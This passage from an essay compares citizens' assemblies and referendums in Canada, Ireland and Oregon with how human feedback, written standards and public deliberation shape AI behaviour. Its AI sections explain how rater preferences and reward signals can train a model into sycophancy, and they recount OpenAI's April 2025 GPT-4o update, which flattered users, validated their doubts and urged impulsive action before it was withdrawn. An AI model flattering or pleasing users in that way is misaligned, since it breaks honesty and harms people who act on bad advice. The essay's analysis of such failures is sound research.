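| Ireland, March 2024 | Protecting family life outside marriage | The family may rest on marriage or "other durable relationships" | 67.7% no |
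| Ireland, March 2024 | Replacing a clause on women's duties in the home with one obliging the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care | The state "shall strive to support" care within families | 73.9% no |

In British Columbia the proposal won a majority in 77 of 79 districts, although few voters understood the new system well. The political scientist Fred Cutler and colleagues found that people who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote yes. Some did so because they trusted its members as ordinary citizens like themselves, which Lafont would call trust in the mirror. But people who had heard of the assembly may have differed in other ways from those who hadn't, and British Columbians also had reasons to dislike the old system. Under it, a party had won power in 1996 with fewer votes than its main rival, and the winner in 2001 had taken all but two of the seats.

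The province voted on the same proposal again in 2009, and support fell to 39%. This time the ballot named the existing system as an alternative instead of asking for a yes or no. Both sides had public money to campaign, and voters could see maps of the large new districts. The assembly's endorsement was the same both times, so it can't explain the drop. Opponents of the change could say that voters were better informed the second time, while supporters could say fewer of them remembered the assembly.

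Ontario's ballot and its result resembled those of 2009. Supporters of reform blamed hostile newspapers and a thin public information campaign, which left many voters knowing little about either the assembly or its proposal. Ontario also hadn't had election results as lopsided as British Columbia's. Or voters may have understood the proposal and disliked it, especially the extra seats for candidates from party lists.

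Ireland's 2015 vote on same-sex marriage followed a Constitutional Convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair, 79% of whom had backed the change. It isn't clear how much this affected voters, because opinion polls already showed a majority in favour and all the main parties supported it. On the same day, 73% of voters rejected an amendment to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates from 35 to 21, even though the Convention had narrowly supported a lower age.

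Supporters of assemblies most often cite Ireland's 2018 abortion vote. The 99 citizens on the assembly took a more liberal position than many politicians expected, and 64% of them favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee then narrowed the plan. It accepted abortion on request up to 12 weeks but rejected some of the grounds the assembly had supported for later abortions. The assembly and the voters answered different questions, so the assembly's 64% is not directly comparable with the 66.4% of voters who chose to remove the ban. Irish opinion had also been changing for decades, and the 2012 death of Savita Halappanavar, who had been refused an abortion in hospital during a miscarriage, had moved many people. The assembly may have influenced politicians most, by showing them that a cross-section of the public could support a proposal they had thought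 too risky.

Parliament's changes mattered more in 2024. An assembly on gender equality wanted the constitution to oblige the state to support care both at home and in the wider community. The government's amendment said only that the state would "strive" to support care by family members, and some disability campaigners opposed it for that reason. The government also chose the phrase "durable relationships", and critics complained that nobody could say what it covered. A short campaign and a wish to punish the government may also have contributed to the defeat. Since voters never saw the assembly's own wording, the result isn't good evidence about whether they would have accepted it.

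These votes are a poor sample of what assemblies recommend, because governments choose which proposals to put to the people. They do show that electorates don't simply follow an assembly, which should reassure anyone who fears blind deference. Voters sometimes disagreed with an assembly, but this counts against Fishkin's claim that its conclusion represents what the public would think if it were informed only if those voters were informed themselves. A referendum of uninformed voters doesn't test that claim.

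### Advice instead of a decision

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review tries to pass on what a panel has learned while leaving the decision to voters. It brings together about 20 to 24 voters, chosen at random to match the state's electorate, for several days of hearings on an upcoming ballot measure. The panellists write a page of key facts, with the best arguments on each side, and the state prints it in the pamphlet it sends to every household with a voter. In the first reviews, the page also gave the number of panellists for and against the measure.

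The first official reviews, in 2010, covered two measures. One panel voted 21 to 3 against longer minimum prison sentences for some crimes, but 57% of voters approved them. The other panel voted 13 to 11 for a system of medical marijuana dispensaries, but about 56% of voters rejected it.

Many voters never read the page, so the results don't rule out an effect on those who did. The communication scholar John Gastil and colleagues tested for one by showing the page on prison sentences to some randomly chosen Oregon voters and not to others. Those who read it were much less likely to support the measure. In later work, he and his colleagues found that readers also became more accurate about the facts, including some that were inconvenient for their side. As in Gilens's experiment, random assignment makes these effects easier to trust.

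In the elections that followed, surveys found that only around half of Oregon's voters had heard of the review. The experiments measure the page's effect on people who read it, and the effect on an election is smaller because many voters don't. If reading the page lowers support for a measure by 20 points but only 30% of voters read it, overall support falls by about 6 points.

Oregon's approach largely answers Lafont's objection. Voters can check the panel's reasons against their own values, and a farmer can accept its facts about flooding but vote against its conclusion. Some voters will copy the majority without reading further, as they might copy a newspaper's endorsement, but the law doesn't require them to. Rolfe's problem remains, because voters who read one page still know less than panelists who spent several days on the subject, so the panel's vote still isn't a forecast of how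 those voters will vote.

### Would people accept the verdict?

People might not defer to an assembly even if they should. The political scientist Micha Germann tested whether they would in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, a survey experiment with 1,308 people. Involving a mini-public could make a decision process seem substantially more legitimate, but even minor biases in the group's membership substantially reduced this gain, and larger ones could eliminate it. Only a few per cent of people invited to join an assembly accept, so most assemblies have some bias of this kind, and organisers who describe their members honestly may gain less trust than they hope.

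The study of Lisbon's assembly uses a similar design. Its researchers show one group of people an assembly with the actual, mostly better-off membership, a second group an assembly that matches the city's mix of classes, and a third group an assembly with no details about class. The researchers expect people to like the general idea of an assembly but to trust it less when they learn that most members are well off.

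People find it easier to consider a process legitimate than to accept a decision they dislike. In experiments published in 2019, the Swedish political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found that people's willingness to accept a decision depended mostly on whether it went their way, and much less on how it was made. An assembly could still get more of the losing side to accept a decision. Suppose 80% of people accept a decision they like, whoever makes it, while 30% accept one they dislike from a parliament and 40% accept it from an assembly. The assembly has persuaded an extra 10% of the losing side, which might be enough to keep a controversial marsh project going. But 60% of that side still reject the result, and choosing the assembly's members more carefully may do little to change that.

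## Whose judgements are used to shape AI systems

A large language model initially only continues text in a way that resembles its training data. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further, largely on people's judgements of its answers. These judgements reflect what people say they like now, so the model's behaviour depends on who those people are and how much they know. Yudkowsky instead wanted an AI to act on what people would want if they knew more.

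### From comparisons to scores

The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which in outline has three steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater chooses the one she prefers.
2. Developers use many such choices to fit a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

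The reward model takes the raters' place in the third step because people couldn't read all the practice answers. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many of the datasets for this kind of training assume the Bradley–Terry model of preference. In that model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

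P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater chooses A over B is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores one point more than B, and to about 88% if A scores two points more. Developers choose the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion of her business plan. One answer praises the plan, and the other accurately points out that her costs will exceed her sales. Unprepared raters, who haven't looked at the figures, prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time. Informed raters, who have checked them, prefer it 20% of the time. If unprepared raters supply a share u of the comparisons, the pooled preference for flattery is

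0.6u + 0.2(1 − u) = 0.2 + 0.4u.

This is more than 50% when u is more than 75%.

| Comparisons from unprepared raters | Preference for the flattering answer | Its score minus the accurate answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 75% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 56% | +0.24 |
| 100% | 60% | +0.41 |

The reward model keeps only the last column. A developer cannot tell from a lead of 0.24 points that the raters who had checked the figures mostly preferred the other answer.

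The threshold also applies to the share of comparisons, not of raters. Suppose half the raters are informed but complete only 10 comparisons an hour because they check the figures, while the other half complete 40. The uninformed raters then supply 80% of the comparisons, and the flattering answer wins with 52% of the total.

The last step of training can turn a narrow preference into a near-constant habit. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the model's original behaviour, and a weaker penalty lets the scores matter more. If the model starts out equally likely to flatter or to be accurate, the standard formula gives

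odds of flattering after training = (odds that raters prefer flattery)^(1/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1 and 90% of comparisons from unprepared raters, the odds are (0.56/0.44)¹⁰, or about 11 to 1, so the model flatters about 92% of the time. With 70% from unprepared raters, it flatters only about 31% of the time.

Some researchers have tried to make the raters more representative. Meta recruited 15,000 people in five countries for its Community Alignment dataset. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing improvised pools of raters with panels drawn by lot under quotas, as organisers do for a citizens' assembly. This could correct a pool with too many young graduates, but the raters would be no better informed. If 90% of the public wouldn't check the business plan's figures, a perfectly representative panel would favour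 flattery by 56% to 44%. A panel of accountants would probably reject the flattery, although accountants may also like blunt answers more than other people do.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written guidelines, and whether users like them.

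The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI still considers this signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how a new signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an accurate answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the accurate answer wins by 0.71 to 0.62. If the main signal's weight falls to 40% and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.62. The two answers tie when users' ratings have about 43% of the weight.

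Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, whose ratings and behaviour suggested that they liked it. The results of the company's automated tests were also generally good, though none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who were experienced model designers, knew the company's guidelines well and spent a lot of time talking to each new model, said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

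OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI spent two days monitoring how people used the model and what they said about it. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

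The case supports paying attention to specialists, but less strongly than it first appears. The testers hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have been uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they are uneasy about half of all releases, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem.

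Users also helped expose the problem once many more of them had tried the model. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for her business plan is rating how the answer feels at the time, and she may rate it differently if she later loses her savings on the plan. However, the people who complained may not have been the ones who had liked the model in the trial, so the episode doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

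OpenAI afterwards said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a release, even when users' ratings looked good. It started adding checks for sycophancy to its required tests and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help with advice that soon proves bad but may not help with flattery that pleases someone for years.

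OpenAI also planned to let users choose between several default personalities, saying that one default couldn't suit all of the about 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Personalisation can deal with differences in taste, since a user who likes jokes needn't impose them on anyone else. But each user still chooses with whatever information she has, and the woman with the business plan might well choose the personality that praises it.

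The company has also looked for ways to detect such problems inside the reward model. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that reward models trained on millions of human judgements can absorb unintended biases, including sycophancy. They developed a method that turns a reward model into a list of readable criteria. A developer who found "agrees with the user" on the list could investigate before using the reward model to train a language model.

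### Written standards

Specialists can also influence a model by writing down how it should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles. This reduces the need for people to rate individual answers.

A written standard lets a specialist rule out flattery once, without relying on thousands of raters to notice it. But OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, so the rule didn't affect the release decision, which relied on other measurements. Rules also need interpretation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a language model to a judge who must apply general rules to cases that nobody foresaw. For example, the principles "be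 supportive" and "be honest" don't determine how to tell someone that her business will fail.

The public can also help write the principles. According to Tech Policy Press' *Let the public govern AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had 1,000 people draft a constitution for AI. In this 2023 project, Collective Constitutional AI, Americans voted online on proposed principles and could add their own. They had no expert briefing or group discussion and gave their views only once, so the project can't show how information would have changed those views.

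Anthropic then trained a model on the public's principles. The company reported that this model did as well as a comparison model on language and maths tests, which suggests that public input needn't make a model less capable. But principles approved by a majority also apply to the people who voted against them, so if 70% want an assistant to refuse a certain kind of request, it will also refuse those requests from the other 30%.

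### OpenAI's comparison with the public

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI tested how closely its own written standard, the Model Spec, matches what people want. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Each person read between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is debatable, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. Participants didn't read the Model Spec and received no briefing on the issues.

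The researchers then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This is some of the most direct evidence of how far a specialist standard and lay judgements differ, but the 80% agreement is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, random guessing would produce 50%. And if participants split 80 to 20 on every pair, no ranking could agree with them more than 80% of the time, so the figure wouldn't show that a fifth of the standard was wrong. OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranking model interpreted the Model Spec,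 so some of the agreement may come from that training.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some of them and deferred or rejected others. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, gives examples. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience on any topic. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults, which the company postponed until it had better safeguards.

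Participants had little reason to think about mass persuasion when ranking four answers to one prompt. OpenAI could consider the effects of sending tailored messages to millions of people, so its refusal may correct a gap in what participants knew. But OpenAI also has a commercial interest in what its models do, and it didn't show participants the final proposals and ask whether they approved. It had the same power over the public's answers as the Irish government had over the assembly's wording in 2024.

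OpenAI's project measured opinions once, so it provides no evidence of how participants' views would change after a briefing. OpenAI admits that participants judged each case without weighing one principle against another, for example by ranking erotica without considering children's safety. It says that better methods would give people more context and more time to deliberate. The project led directly to revisions to the Model Spec, but OpenAI reported no test of whether they changed how a model behaved.

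### What people mean by "truthful"

Many people want AI to be honest, but they may disagree about which answers are honest. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries had written for an imaginary AI system. The most common request was for truthfulness, which 49% of people made, followed by a helpful and friendly manner, at 23%.

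Most people who asked for truthfulness used words such as "factual" or "accurate" without explaining them. Those who did explain wanted different things:

- some wanted every side of a question, so that they could make up their own minds;
- others wanted reliable sources, preferably ones that reflected a consensus of experts;
- a smaller group trusted scientific processes such as peer review;
- some wanted facts that were unpopular or that others might call politically incorrect.

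Suppose two raters compare two answers about a herbal remedy. One answer reports the expert consensus that the remedy doesn't work and cites the evidence. The other gives equal space to doctors and to people who say it cured them. The first rater chooses the expert answer and the second the balanced one, and both believe they have chosen the truthful answer. If raters split evenly, the reward model will give the two answers equal scores, and something unrelated, such as a friendlier tone, may determine which kind the language model learns to give. If they split 60 to 40, training will favour the larger group's idea of truth for everybody.

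Participants disagreed openly about other traits. About 15% mentioned whether an AI should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't, and the rest had mixed feelings. A compromise might be something neither side asked for, such as a mildly chatty assistant. Among all participants, 18% objected to AI that is biased or tries to influence users, but some complained of a white, male, Eurocentric viewpoint and others of a "woke/liberal" one.

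Many people also attached conditions, such as asking an AI not to sound human unless the user requests it. A rater who can only choose between two answers can't express such conditions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that the choice doesn't show the rater's reasons, how strongly they feel, or whether they are thinking of themselves or of the public good. The developers of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, asked raters to consider helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but still combined the results into one reward signal.

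These participants were unprepared English-speaking online workers who typically took 13 minutes to complete a survey of about 20 questions, and their instructions averaged 40 words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale therefore treat the answers as "top of mind" preferences. The 51% who didn't mention truthfulness presumably don't want to read falsehoods, and may just have thought of something else first. Classifying the answers also required judgement. Two people who classified the same sample reached an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

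Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also argue that current training methods must be failing to identify what people want, since leading models still often invent facts. This is less convincing, because a developer may know that users want accurate answers and still not know how to build a model that always gives them.

Some disagreements about truthfulness might shrink with better information. A rater who wants equal space for both sides of a medical question could change her mind after learning that one side has fifty good trials and the other has none. But a rater who distrusts medical experts has reason to distrust a briefing they wrote. Replacing unprepared raters with informed ones would then partly mean choosing whose idea of reliable evidence to use.

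Developers could at least record people's reasons. For *CoVal*, an OpenAI follow-up to the collective alignment project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected participants' explicit criteria for judging answers to disputed prompts. Scores based on these criteria predicted rankings that the researchers hadn't used to produce the scores. In the herbal remedy example, such criteria could show that one rater wanted expert sources and the other wanted both sides. A company would still have to decide how much weight to give each criterion.

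In *Justice After Identity*, W. Russell Neuman (2026) argues that a system trained to win raters' approval is aligned with that procedure and not necessarily with justice. If a population strongly supported a discriminatory policy, for example, a model that refused to endorse it could look misaligned. He also warns that one moderate answer can hide disagreement between groups with incompatible values. His first objection applies to informed raters as well, since people can know the facts and still want to treat others unfairly. But someone has to decide when to overrule the raters, and that person's judgement needs a justification too.

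### Deliberating about AI

The most thorough attempts to inform people before asking them have used Deliberative Polls. Tech Policy Press describes two early forums in which 1,500 people from six countries, including Brazil, Germany and India, deliberated about chatbots and AI agents, which can plan and take actions for a user, such as booking a flight. Participants were open to various uses of chatbots as long as users were properly informed.

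In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online Deliberative Poll with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from the United States and India took part. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing material for balance and accuracy.

Participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to these riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy and needed their approval before completing an action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, they also consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. People in both countries preferred agents that adapt to a user's culture, but wanted the agent to ask about it instead of guessing from location or language.

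These conditions are more useful to a designer than a simple yes or no to medical agents, but they don't necessarily show that deliberation changed anyone's mind. Someone who says she would let an agent pay a bill if she could approve it first may have thought so before the event. Neither Stanford's account nor Meta's gives before-and-after figures or mentions a control group.

A separate event the month before did have control groups. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a Deliberative Poll with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, who discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about consumers. The topic was regulation, so the results bear more on what lawmakers should require than on how a company should train a chatbot. The Colorado group was also small, with a margin of error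 of about 14 percentage points on an evenly divided question.

The main projects on how AI systems should behave differ in both preparation and results:

| Project | Were participants informed first? | Evidence of changed views | What changed as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | No briefing | None, because participants answered once | Anthropic trained a model on the public's principles |
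| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | No briefing | None, because participants answered once | OpenAI revised its Model Spec |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | Briefing, experts and discussion | Openness to riskier uses with safeguards, which may not be a change | Stanford and Meta name no changed model or product |

The best-prepared participants therefore had the least visible effect on a model. That may be partly because the forum discussed general policies for agents, which are harder to turn into training data than rankings of answers. The Deliberative Democracy Lab planned another forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of questions.

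A company could connect deliberation to training more directly by asking forum participants to compare pairs of answers before and after a briefing, then fitting a separate reward model to each set of choices. Suppose 58% prefer the flattering answer about the business plan before the briefing and 30% do afterwards. Training a language model with the first reward model would lead it to flatter, whereas using the second would lead it to be accurate.

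If the company used the second one, most of its users still wouldn't have had the briefing. Many would prefer the flattering model in a short trial, as OpenAI's users apparently did in April 2025, and some might switch to a competitor that offered it. The company would have to accept lower ratings at first and find another way to tell whether the accurate model was serving users better.
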